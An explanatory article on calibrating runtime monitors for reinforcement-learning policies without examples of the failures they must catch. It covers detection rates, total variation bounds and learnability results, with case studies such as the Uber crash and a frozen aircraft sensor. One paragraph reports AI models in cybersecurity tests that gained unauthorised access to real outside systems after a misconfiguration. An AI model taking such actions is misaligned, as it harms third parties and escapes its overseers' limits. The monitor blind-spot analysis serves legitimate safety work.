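# Unknown unknowns in safety-critical reinforcement learning: calibrating and testing a runtime monitor without examples of what it must catch

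## Policies, monitors and unforeseen events

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program, usually called an agent, acts in a real or simulated environment, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour actions that increase it. Researchers have applied the method to steering stratospheric balloons and controlling blood glucose. In such settings a bad decision can do harm, and conditions can change unexpectedly after training. A runtime monitor is a separate component that observes the trained agent as it runs, and raises an alarm or hands over control when the situation stops resembling normal operation. Monitors are difficult to build because their builders often have no recordings of the events they most need to catch.

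### A robot arm learns to move a box

Consider a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, which has to pick up a box from a table and carry it to a goal position. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, used this task to study what monitors contribute to safety. At each time step the agent receives a list of 25 numbers, the state, which describes the position and motion of the gripper and the box and gives the location of the goal. It returns four numbers, the action, which direct the movement of the hand. The simulator then works out what happens next. In symbols,

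sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the action, and f the transition function. The weight of the box and the friction in the joints are part of f, and so is everything else about how this small world behaves.

The reward is −1 for every step at which the box is not yet at the goal and 0 once it is there, so a quick delivery scores better than a slow one. The policy, written π, is the function that turns states into actions. Training adjusts its parameters to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

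J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The box and the goal start in new random places in every episode (one full run of the task), which stops the policy from memorising a single movement. After three million training steps, Haider and colleagues froze the parameters. In 100 episodes under the training conditions, the frozen policy delivered the box 99 times and never let it fall to the floor, or onto the table from more than ten centimetres up.

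Freezing a policy is attractive for safety work because the policy in operation is the one its developers tested. However, a frozen policy cannot learn from anything that happens afterwards.

### Why the policy always produces an action

The policy is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions that turns any 25 input numbers into four output numbers. No step checks whether the input describes a gripper and a box, or whether the situation resembles those in training. If a broken sensor reported zero for every reading, the network would still output a movement command that looked no different from a sensible one. Subtler faults have the same effect. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes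 Fahrenheit, so every temperature it passes on is a valid number with the wrong meaning.

*Resilient Radio Access Networks* (Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that enough training would prepare a policy for rare events. Such training minimises an average loss that weights each situation by its probability. An event with probability ε and a loss of at most L adds at most εL to that average, and this amount goes to zero along with ε. For example, an event with a one-in-a-million chance and a loss of 1,000 adds only 0.001, so preparing for it can lower the average by no more than that. Even this small contribution requires the event to be in the training distribution, and an event missing from the simulator adds nothing.

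Matthiesen and colleagues write about mobile phone networks, but their argument doesn't depend on anything specific to those networks. They conclude that the system should keep learning while it operates. A frozen policy can't do this, so a monitor is a more modest remedy. The monitor has to detect that conditions have changed, which is easier than choosing how to respond.

### Why this differs from sorting photographs

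Much of the research on unfamiliar inputs began with classifiers, programs that sort photographs into categories. Mistaking a cat for a dog doesn't change which photograph a classifier receives next, but the arm's mistakes affect its later inputs, because the transition function determines the next state from the current state and the action aₜ.

Suppose the box weighs twenty times what it weighed in training. Weight is not among the 25 numbers, so the readings are ordinary at first and the arm reaches for the box as usual. When the gripper closes and lifts, the box may lag or slip, leaving the arm in a state that training rarely or never produced. The policy still issues an action, and the next state may be even more unusual. A monitor that checks one reading at a time can miss this change, because the anomaly is in how one reading follows another. It may also be unable to detect anything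 until the policy has already acted.

"Unfamiliar" is also harder to define for a control task than for a classifier. If a classifier was trained on cats and dogs, a photograph of a horse is plainly unfamiliar because horses were not among the training categories. Each photograph also has a correct label. Haider and colleagues point out that a control task has no list of known categories, and usually no agreed right action for a given state against which to mark the policy. For example, several quite different movements may get the box to the goal.

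Researchers therefore define the unfamiliar by its cause. Data recorded while the policy runs under its training conditions are in-distribution, or normal. A disturbance is a change in the sensors, actuators, dynamics or surroundings, and the situations it produces are out-of-distribution (OOD). The definition has to leave open whether these situations are dangerous, because an unfamiliar situation may be harmless and a completed task may have been unsafe along the way. When Haider and colleagues ran their frozen policy on the heavy box, it still delivered the box in 82 of 100 episodes, but it dropped the box dangerously in 30. Since only 18 episodes failed, at least 12 of the episodes with dangerous drops counted as successes.

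### Score, threshold and fallback

A monitor that could run alongside this policy has three parts. The first computes a score at every step, a single number that is higher the less the situation resembles normal operation. The score might be the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded state. The second part is a threshold, and a score above it raises the alarm. The third is the fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour that then takes over. For the arm, Haider and colleagues' fallback was simply to stop moving the motors, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway would need a better one. They observe that detection is useless without a fallback that can keep the system in a safe state.

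To judge a monitor one counts its alarms. Suppose a tester runs 100 normal episodes and 100 episodes with a disturbance, and gets these (invented) results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal episodes | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Disturbed episodes | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The false alarm rate is the share of normal episodes that trigger an alarm, here 4%. The detection rate is the share of disturbed episodes that do, here 70%, and the miss rate is the remaining 30%. Many papers call the first two the false positive rate and the true positive rate. One can also count steps instead of episodes, but the resulting rates can be very different. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of normal steps, and those alarms are independent of one another, about 40% of normal episodes 50 steps long will contain at least one.

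The equal totals in the table also make the monitor look better than it would in real operation, where disturbances may be rare. If one episode in 1,000 contained a disturbance, this monitor would raise about 40 false alarms per 1,000 episodes and would still have a 30% chance of missing the disturbance.

Lowering the threshold catches more disturbances but also disrupts more normal runs. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. For example, suppose three normal samples score 1, 2 and 4, and three disturbed samples score 3, 5 and 6. The disturbed sample scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 3 and 4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The AUROC is 0.5 for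 an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one.

Anyone with a working policy can fill in the first row of the table by running the policy. The second row and the AUROC are harder to fill in because they require disturbed episodes, which means someone must already have thought of a disturbance.

### Unknown unknowns, from weapons projects to road vehicles

Engineers called events that nobody thinks of "unknown unknowns" long before they worked with learned policies. The term appears occasionally in the 1950s and early 1960s, and it was common in American defence procurement by the end of the 1960s. In 1968, Lieutenant General William Bunker divided the technical problems of developing complex weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns. The same year, Hudson Drake of the aerospace company North American Rockwell argued in an industry study that contractors had to deal with "unanticipated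 unknowns" as well as known ones. In August 1969, a *Fortune* headline about the aircraft maker Lockheed shortened the phrase to "unk-unks".

In 1979 the consultant E. D'Appolonia distinguished known unknowns from unknown unknowns in evidence to a Canadian inquiry into uranium mining. D'Appolonia defined a known unknown as a condition that one can reasonably anticipate but cannot quantify from past experience, and an unknown unknown as one that neither experience nor theory gives any reason to expect.

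The phrase also circulated at NASA, and Donald Rumsfeld remembered first hearing a version of it in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of the agency. On 12 February 2002 Rumsfeld, by then US Secretary of Defense, was asked at a news briefing about the lack of evidence that Iraq's government was supplying terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction. In his reply he distinguished the things we know we do not know from "the ones we don't know we don't know". Matthiesen and colleagues credit him with popularising the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", which they use for anticipated and unanticipated events respectively.

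A heavier box is a known unknown for a robot arm. The arm's designers can name it and therefore simulate it, even though they cannot predict when one will appear. An unknown unknown is a kind of event that nobody had named before it occurred. Nobody can give an example in advance, because naming the event would make it a known unknown.

The same division organises ISO 21448, the main safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published it in January 2019 as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a specification aimed chiefly at driver assistance. In June 2022, ISO replaced it with a full standard of the same title that covers all levels of driving automation, and in July 2026 it began work on a draft of the second edition. An older series, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from faulty electronics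 and software, while ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when every part works as built but the function is not good enough for the situation. In one example from the 2019 text, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of the scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour. The 2019 version used "safe" and "unsafe" for what the current version calls "not hazardous" and "hazardous". The older terms are still in use, for instance in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026).

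| | Not hazardous (safe) | Hazardous (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Situations that the system handles as intended | "Area 2": developers assess the risk and modify the function to reduce it |
| **Unknown** | Surprises that do no harm | "Area 3": developers search for such scenarios and test whether the remaining risk is low enough |

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) identifies the explicit attention to the bottom right-hand cell as the original part of the approach. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress that the area of a cell represents the number of scenarios in it, not how dangerous they are. The risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does, so a small cell can account for most of the risk.

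Haider and colleagues extend this scheme from cars to reinforcement learning in general, and treat the monitor as a defence during operation against scenarios missing from the design-time analysis. The fit is good but not exact, because "unknown" in the standard describes what the developers know, while a monitor can only compare the present situation with its data. A heavy box is out-of-distribution for a policy that was never trained with one, even if its designers had discussed heavy boxes. It is more worrying when an event that no designer imagined produces readings so close to normal that the monitor's score barely changes.

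The people who build a monitor usually have plenty of normal runs and can generate more overnight, but they have no runs from the bottom right-hand cell. They therefore have to set and test the alarm without an example of what it must catch.

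## Decide which events can be labelled

The most direct way to build a monitor would be to record many dangerous and harmless situations, label each one, and train a classifier to tell them apart, as spam filters learn from marked emails. This approach faces four separate difficulties, some easier to get around than others.

### Why labels run out

A label attaches a category to a recording. To record an event on purpose, an engineer must first name it, which makes it a known unknown. Haider and colleagues concede that the disturbances in their own tests, strictly speaking, stopped being unknown unknowns once someone defined them.

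An engineer can label the outcome instead of the cause, marking every episode in which the box fell without knowing why it fell. However, the recordings include only the causes that occurred during recording. Experiments are needed to find out whether a classifier trained on these recordings would recognise a fall with a new cause.

Naming an event does not produce examples of it either. Suppose that a certain kind of event happens at random, on average once in 10 million hours. A million hours of operation then contain 0.1 such events on average, and the probability of at least one is

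1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. A 95% chance of recording it even once requires about 30 million hours. For comparison, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) puts the driverless taxi company's experience at more than 100 million miles. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour (an assumption), that is five million hours, and the chance of having met the event is about 39%.

There may be many such kinds of event. If there were 1,000, each this rare, a million hours would contain about 100 surprises, or one every 10,000 hours. Yet about 905 of the 1,000 kinds would not have occurred at all. An operator could therefore label every incident and still have no example of most kinds of event that could happen.

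Engineers could try to cause the events deliberately, but this can endanger people and equipment. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, object that failures of a deployed robot can be catastrophic, so collecting them defeats the purpose of a safety monitor. Instead, they had a person supervise the robot and take over when it seemed about to go wrong, and they used the moments just before each takeover as examples of failure. Their robot learned by imitating people, but the labelling method could also be used with reinforcement learning. It requires a supervisor who can see the danger coming. A simulator removes the physical danger, but it can produce only the events that its programmers made possible.

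The remaining difficulty is specific to control. A photograph has one correct label, but whether a state of the robot arm is dangerous depends on the policy that acts next. If the box lies at the edge of the table, a policy that lifts it straight up will do no harm, while one that drags it sideways first may push it off. Retraining the policy can therefore make old labels wrong.

The recordings used for the failure detector in *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) give an idea of the size of the effect. Two robot policies that had learned from demonstrations attempted the same set of simulated tasks. π₀ failed in 21 of 502 runs, and OpenVLA failed in 89 of 500. The label "disturbed" avoids this problem because it describes only the environment, but it doesn't indicate whether the monitor should intervene.

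### Three causes of unfamiliar situations

Haider and colleagues distinguish three reasons a policy may encounter an unfamiliar situation. Hodge and colleagues sort unfamiliar inputs to a traffic sign detector in nearly the same way, and their examples fit the same three categories.

| Cause | Robot arm | Traffic sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Changed environment | The box is heavier than it ever was in training | A car developed for Europe meets a Chinese sign |
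| Too little exploration | The arm hardly ever visited one corner of the table in training | A rare sign appears in only a few training images |
| Insufficient learning | The arm often visited the corner, but its network was too small or later training overwrote the lesson | The training settings that gave the best overall score left one sign unlearned |

Haider and colleagues count only a changed environment as an unknown unknown, because developers could discover the other gaps without thinking of anything new. They could run the policy for longer in the training environment, start it from more positions, and look for failures. These tests would not reveal how the policy handles a change to the environment, such as a heavier box, because the simulator stays the same.

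This correctly describes what the training environment contains, but it depends heavily on what "could" means. If a simulator produces an event once in 10 million hours, its users are hardly better off than if it never did. The scheme also ignores what engineers have thought of. A heavier box is a change in the environment, but it is a known unknown because engineers have already considered it.

The three causes are more useful for planning what to search for. Where exploration or learning was insufficient, developers can search the simulator for failures, label them, and train the policy further, which is better than leaving the policy unfixed and adding an alarm. Where the environment may change, they can simulate the changes they can name.

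### What builders gain from labels

Some researchers train detectors on labelled anomalies anyway, with some success. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) did this without specifying which anomalies the detectors had to catch. They trained detectors on normal data and on a large collection of unrelated data, which they labelled as outliers, and relied on the detectors to generalise to anomalies that were in neither collection. Labelling took almost no effort, because the unrelated data were obviously not normal. Detection improved significantly in their experiments on images and text.

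*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that this method is less suitable when the normal data are very diverse or the anomalies are subtle. Random photographs were a poor guide to manufacturing defects, because a scratched metal part looks much more like an intact one than like a photograph of a beach. The same problem is likely in control. Random numbers in place of the arm's 25 readings might teach a detector to notice a broken sensor, but a heavy box produces almost normal readings, which the random numbers don't resemble.

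Recorded failures are closer to the harm that a monitor should prevent. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) built a detector for vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and return robot movements. They have good reason to want labels, because people constantly give these robots new tasks, and a monitor that treated everything unfamiliar as a failure would keep stopping the robots unnecessarily.

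Gu and colleagues ran several such policies and labelled each complete run as a success or a failure, which did not require knowing why a run failed. They then trained a small network to predict the label from the policy's internal activations. On a real robot, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, or 780 labelled runs.

The detector's AUROC, averaged over the simulated benchmarks, was about 0.82 on tasks it had trained on and 0.77 or 0.78 on new ones, depending on the network design. The best competing method reached 0.74 on new tasks. Gu and colleagues explain the detector's performance on new tasks by a shared "failure zone", meaning that a failing policy's internal activations look similar even when the tasks differ. Because the new tasks came from the same benchmarks as the old ones, these results are evidence about new tasks under fairly familiar conditions,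 and much weaker evidence about a new kind of disturbance.

Rajaprakash and colleagues tested the same detector under changed conditions, including clutter, different lighting, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. They then improved it by adding labelled runs with staged changes of this sort, such as a stuffed toy placed on the table as a distraction. The improved version beat the original in all four combinations of policy and setting, two in simulation and two on a real robot. A detector trained on simulated runs, with its threshold set on real ones, also did better than one that used a small set of real runs for both. Builders can therefore do some of the dangerous data collection in simulation.

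Rajaprakash and colleagues report the improvement in F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that were correct. For π₀ on the real robot, F1 averaged over nine alarm settings rose from 0.41 to 0.54. This is still below the 0.73 that raising the alarm in every run would have scored, because more than half of the runs failed. In the other three combinations, the improved detector beat this trivial rule by 0.04 to 0.23. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that detection may still get worse under disturbances unlike those they collected.

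General-purpose vision-language models may help with events that no engineer on the project has thought of. They have learned from enormous collections of pictures and text, in which other people may have described such events. One of these models might therefore recognise that a mattress on a motorway is a hazard even if no engineer had listed it.

Gu and colleagues object that querying a large model adds too much delay for controlling a robot in real time. Faster models would weaken that objection, but they would not help with a disturbance that a camera cannot show, such as the weight of a box. Large models are most promising for visible hazards, such as the mattress, when the system has a few seconds to respond.

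### Whether labels help with new kinds of anomaly

In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) tested whether labels for one kind of anomaly help detect other kinds. They trained one detector on normal data alone and another on the same data plus labelled examples of one kind of anomaly. They set both thresholds to give the same false alarm rate, then compared the detection rates for each kind of anomaly.

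In data on the misuse of mobile phone frequencies, adding labels for one kind of misuse raised detection of that kind and a similar one from almost zero to over 93%, but reduced detection of two dissimilar kinds by more than 50%.

The damage depended on which anomalies Ye and colleagues labelled. In one experiment, the normal data were pictures of tops. Labelled shirts, which look much like tops, helped the detector find pullovers, but detection of dissimilar items such as boots either stayed about the same or fell substantially. Labelled sneakers, which look nothing like tops, raised detection of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags to 80% or more and hardly affected the rest. Using shirts and sneakers together improved detection of most items, but trousers became harder to detect in all three mixtures tested.

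Their explanation is that anomalies close to the normal data change the scores greatly and unevenly. This is a problem for anyone building a monitor, because labels seem most valuable for faults that look almost normal.

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) contains a similar comparison. A classifier trained on normal data and a broad set of unrelated outliers reached an AUROC of 0.98. When the same type of classifier was trained on a limited selection of the true anomalies instead, its AUROC was 0.75 on the full range of anomalies.

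The gap can be larger. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) reports a detector that, in simulated network traffic, caught 100% of attacks by known scripted policies and 3% of attacks by unseen ones, with no false alarms. Testing it only on the known policies would have shown no errors.

These results are consistent with the better transfer that Gu and colleagues found. Failed runs of one robot policy on different tasks apparently have something in common inside the network, whereas boots and pullovers may have nothing in common except that they are not tops. The more a new event resembles the labelled ones in whatever the detector measures, the more the labels help. Nobody can check that resemblance beforehand for an event that nobody has named.

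### Three events that developers had not provided for

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The vehicle's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, changed the classification several times, and failed to predict that her path would cross the car's. Fortune (2019) quotes the board's explanation that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The human operator, who might have intervened, was looking down at the centre console, according to Bus & Motorcoach News, which cited the board's account.

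The board's findings concern how the system classified a road user and predicted her path. The board did not identify a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers could have named this event in advance, since people often cross roads away from crosswalks, and they could have staged it with a dummy on a test track. Uber later told the board that its revised software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

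The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 is a less straightforward case. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) described Waymo cars stopping abruptly at junctions or in the middle of them. Yet Waymo had identified this kind of event in advance and prepared for it. The company says its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

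However, the cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing, and so many did so at once that a backlog built up. Waymo says that this procedure had worked in smaller outages. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage disrupted mobile phone networks, and points to the danger of robotaxis losing contact with their remote helpers. Waymo's account attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention reinforcement learning. The company had not provided for a familiar event happening in so many places at once that it overloaded the fallback. A monitor checking one car at one junction might have detected little that was new.

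Reinforcement learning is more relevant to a series of incidents at the AI company Anthropic, since developers commonly use it in the later training of language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 covers cybersecurity tests in which the company told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were mistakenly connected to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed in July. The immediate cause of the connection was a misconfiguration, so the incidents are not evidence that reinforcement learning caused the change in conditions.

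They do show how hard it can be to label events, even afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's automated search of 141,000 transcripts initially missed a fourth incident, although the company knew by then what it was looking for. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further incidents.

In hindsight, all three events look easier to name than they were. Even so, a more thorough list would probably have included the pedestrian, and perhaps the faulty connection. Naming events is worthwhile even though the list can never be complete.

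### A rule for sorting events

Engineers should record and label an event if someone can describe it precisely enough to reproduce it and they can stage it, in a simulator or under controlled conditions, safely and realistically enough for the recordings to resemble the real event. They should treat all other events as unlabelled, including those they can name but cannot stage.

| Event | Named? | Staged? | Treatment |
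|---|---|---|---|
| A box twenty times heavier | Yes | Yes, in the simulator | Label |
| A pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Yes | Yes, with a dummy on a test track | Label |
| A city-wide power cut | Yes | In part: dark signals are easy to simulate, but overloaded helpers and phone networks are harder | Label the part that the simulation reproduces well |
| An event on nobody's list | No | No | Unlabelled |

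The recordings should come from the frozen policy that will be deployed, and engineers need to check the danger labels again whenever they retrain the policy. They can first use the labelled failures to improve the policy, then train a detector for the failures that remain.

That detector should run beside one fitted only to normal data, because Ye and colleagues' results suggest that adding labelled anomalies to a single detector's training data can make it worse at detecting other kinds of anomaly. Liu and colleagues split the task in a similar way. Their monitor first checked whether the robot's predicted states were far from those in human demonstrations, then ran the failure classifier only on states that passed this check.

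Running two detectors can increase false alarms. If each raises a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes, the pair will do so in up to 2%. But adding labels cannot make the normal-data detector worse at catching unlabelled events, as long as its threshold stays the same.

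## Know what normal data can and cannot establish

A detector fitted only to normal data has to catch every event that nobody could label. More normal runs give a more precise estimate of its false alarm rate, but no number of them can show how often it will miss an unforeseen event unless its builders also assume something about that event.

### Why normal runs reveal only one of the two error rates

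Let P be the probability distribution of the monitor's inputs in normal operation, and Q their distribution during some unforeseen event. An input can be a single reading, all 25 of the robot arm's readings at one step, or the record of a whole episode. Once engineers have fixed the score and the threshold, every possible input either raises the alarm or doesn't. Call the set of inputs that raise it A. Then

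false alarm rate = P(A)

detection rate = Q(A)

where P(A) is the probability that an input drawn from P falls in A. The first rate doesn't depend on Q, and the second doesn't depend on P.

Running the policy under normal conditions draws samples from P. If 10 of 1,000 fresh normal episodes raise the alarm, the false alarm rate is probably near 1%, and standard statistics can put an upper bound on it. These episodes are compatible with any detection rate from 0% to 100%, because none of them came from Q. A million normal episodes would give a more precise estimate of the false alarm rate but still no information about the detection rate.

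Making the monitor more sensitive doesn't solve this problem. If a monitor raises no alarm on some inputs, it misses every event that produces only those inputs. Formally, let A be the set of inputs that raise an alarm and Q the distribution of inputs during an event. If Q puts all its probability outside A, then Q(A) = 0. The only monitor that can't miss events this way raises an alarm on every input, so its false alarm rate is 100%.

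An event can escape the monitor without being confined to inputs the monitor accepts. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that for practically any score there are distributions Q, different from P, that the monitor flags as often as it flags normal inputs, because a score reduces many numbers to one. Suppose a monitor scores each step by the distance of the box from the centre of the table. If a fault always put the box on the left-hand side, with the same distribution of distances as before, the inputs would change a great deal but the distribution of scores would stay the same. With a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor would detect 1% of the disturbed steps, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores is only useful once someone has specified which events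 matter.

### How much any monitor could detect

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of inputs:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets A

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When there are finitely many possible inputs, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose a sensor reports "low", "medium" or "high" with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in normal operation, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 during an event. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which sum to 0.4, so the distance is 0.2.

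The monitor's own alarm set is one of the sets in this definition, so Q(A) − P(A) can't exceed the distance. Rearranging gives

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + TV(P, Q)

In the example, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate can detect the event from a single reading at most 21% of the time. This limit applies even if the designer knows Q perfectly, so it shows where a better score won't help. Until the gripper closes on the heavy box, the arm's readings have the same distribution as in a normal run, so the distance is zero and no monitor of those readings can do better than chance. The engineers would need another sensor or a longer record.

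The bound doesn't work in the other direction. A large distance means that some alarm set would separate the two distributions well, but the monitor may use a different one.

### The frozen sensor

A monitor might track one reading, z, rescaled so that in normal operation it follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The score is |z|, the distance from the mean, and the threshold is 2.576, which 1% of normal scores exceed.

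If a disturbance adds δ to every reading, the detection rate per reading is

1 − Φ(2.576 − δ) + Φ(−2.576 − δ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal reading is below x. A shift of one standard deviation gives 0.0575 + 0.0002, or about 6%. A shift of three gives about 66%. If instead the sensor freezes at its mean, z is 0 at every step, the score is 0, and the monitor never raises the alarm.

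The total variation distances are about 0.38 for the shift of one, 0.87 for the shift of three, and 1 for the frozen sensor. The frozen sensor's distance is 1 because a reading that varies continuously has zero probability of being exactly 0. In principle, this makes the frozen sensor the easiest of the three disturbances to detect, yet it is the only one this monitor always misses.

Other alarm rules have the same false alarm rate and very different blind spots:

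| Condition | Alarm if z is beyond 2.576 on either side | Alarm if z is above 2.326 | Alarm if z is within 0.0125 of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Shifted up by 1 | 6% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Shifted up by 3 | 66% | 75% | 0.01% |
| Shifted down by 3 | 66% | almost 0% | 0.01% |
| Frozen at the mean | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Normal runs only fill in the first row, so they give no reason to reject the rule in the last column, even though it looks absurd. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) make the general point in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that there are infinitely many ways to mark off 95% of a standard normal distribution as normal. Engineers prefer to flag the tails because they expect faults to cause extreme values.

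Waiting longer helps detect some disturbances. If successive readings are independent, a shift of one standard deviation will raise at least one alarm in about 95% of 50-step episodes, although about 40% of normal episodes will also contain one. The frozen sensor will never raise an alarm, however long the episode lasts. A second check, for identical readings in a row, would catch it immediately. But engineers add this check because they have thought of frozen sensors. A faulty sensor that replayed an old normal recording would pass both checks.

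Sensors do get stuck in practice. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean on a flight before its handover from one airline to another. FlightGlobal reports that water had entered at least two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft, and froze at cruising altitude. According to the French accident investigators, BEA, two sensors stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet. A sensor stuck in that position keeps giving a normal reading for level flight. The crew didn't realise that the sensors had failed, and inadvertently let the aircraft stall during a low-speed test. Because human pilots were flying, the accident is evidence about sensors, not learned policies.

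### Detection can be impossible even without overlap

The engineer chose the alarm rules above by hand. Learning theorists have asked whether an algorithm could instead learn a good alarm set from samples of P.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a collection of pairs (P, Q), any of which might be the true one. The algorithm receives samples from P only. Its error is a weighted average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate, with weights that depend on how common the event is. Detection is learnable for the collection if a single algorithm, given enough samples, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error whichever pair is true.

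If the collection contains every possible pair, detection isn't learnable, because in some pairs the same input can come from normal operation or from the event. Whether the alarm should go off for such an input depends on how common the event is, which can't be determined from normal data.

Fang and colleagues then considered only pairs that never overlap, which should be much easier. They proved that detection still isn't learnable with ordinary fully connected neural networks unless the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital sensor has finitely many readings, but 25 readings of 16 bits each can occur in 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, roughly 10¹²⁰, so the exception is of little practical use. They found similar obstacles when they measured performance by AUROC, so choosing a better threshold wouldn't solve the problem.

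These results for non-overlapping pairs depend on limits to the family of detectors that the algorithm can choose from. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limits and showed that detection can still be impossible. Their proof compares two situations:

- Normal readings fall evenly between 0 and 1.
- Normal readings do the same except that they avoid a tiny gap, and the event always produces one particular value inside that gap. The probability removed from the gap goes to a reading of 3.

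In the second situation, the abnormal readings fall in a gap between the normal ones, so the two never coincide. But if the gap is a millionth wide, 10,000 normal readings have about a 99% chance of looking the same in both situations. An algorithm that accepts values between the ones it has seen will miss the event in the second situation, and one that rejects them will raise constant false alarms in the first. More data doesn't solve this problem, because the gap could always be narrower.

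If a share α of all inputs comes from the event, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for every non-overlapping pair. For α = ½, this bound is ¼. The construction also disproved a conjecture about when detection would be learnable, which Fang and colleagues had made in an earlier version of their work.

Garov and Chaudhuri also proved a "no free lunch" theorem, named after older results showing that no learning method can do well on every problem. Its proof is a counting argument. In an example with 300 possible inputs, 200 are normal and equally likely, 100 are abnormal, and nothing is known about which are which. An algorithm that sees 100 normal samples has at least 100 normal inputs still to see, and it can't tell them from the abnormal ones. If it raises the alarm on everything new, it stops at least half of normal operation, and if it accepts everything new, it misses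 every abnormal input. When a third of the inputs in operation are abnormal, its expected error is at least one third for some ways of dividing the 300 inputs into normal and abnormal, which is no better than a monitor that never raises the alarm.

The theorem applies whenever arbitrarily many inputs could be split into normal and abnormal in every possible way, with any probabilities assigned to them. Success therefore requires ruling out some of these splits.

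### Two assumptions that make detection learnable

Normal data can rule out missed detections if every abnormal input is assumed to be more than a known distance τ from every normal one. The monitor can then accept any input within τ of a recorded normal input and raise the alarm for the rest. It never misses an abnormal input, because none can be that close to a normal one. Its false alarms become rarer as the recordings fill the normal region.

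Smoothness can take the place of a known gap. The condition, called Hölder continuity, limits how fast a probability density f can change between two inputs x and y:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^γ

The engineer has to know the constants C and γ, and normal and abnormal inputs must still not overlap. The density of Q is then zero at every normal input. If that density is smooth, it can rise only gradually from there, so very little of the event's probability lies close to normal data. It is also enough for the density of P to be smooth instead, in which case the monitor accepts only regions where normal data are dense enough. Either assumption rules out an event concentrated in a gap between normal inputs that the data cannot reveal.

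These guarantees are more useful when learnability is uniform, meaning that an engineer can name in advance a number of samples that will be enough whichever pair is true. If learnability is non-uniform, some finite number is enough for each pair, but no single number is enough for all of them. A known gap by itself gives only non-uniform learnability, because normal operation might be spread over one room or a thousand warehouses. The algorithm can keep collecting data until it has covered nearly all of the normal region, but nobody can say beforehand how long that will take. If the engineer also knows a limit R on the width of the normal region, learnability becomes uniform. The same is true of the smoothness condition.

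*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) questions whether non-uniform learnability is a useful notion. It has some value for a builder because it shows that collecting data will eventually work, but it can't tell the builder how much data to plan for.

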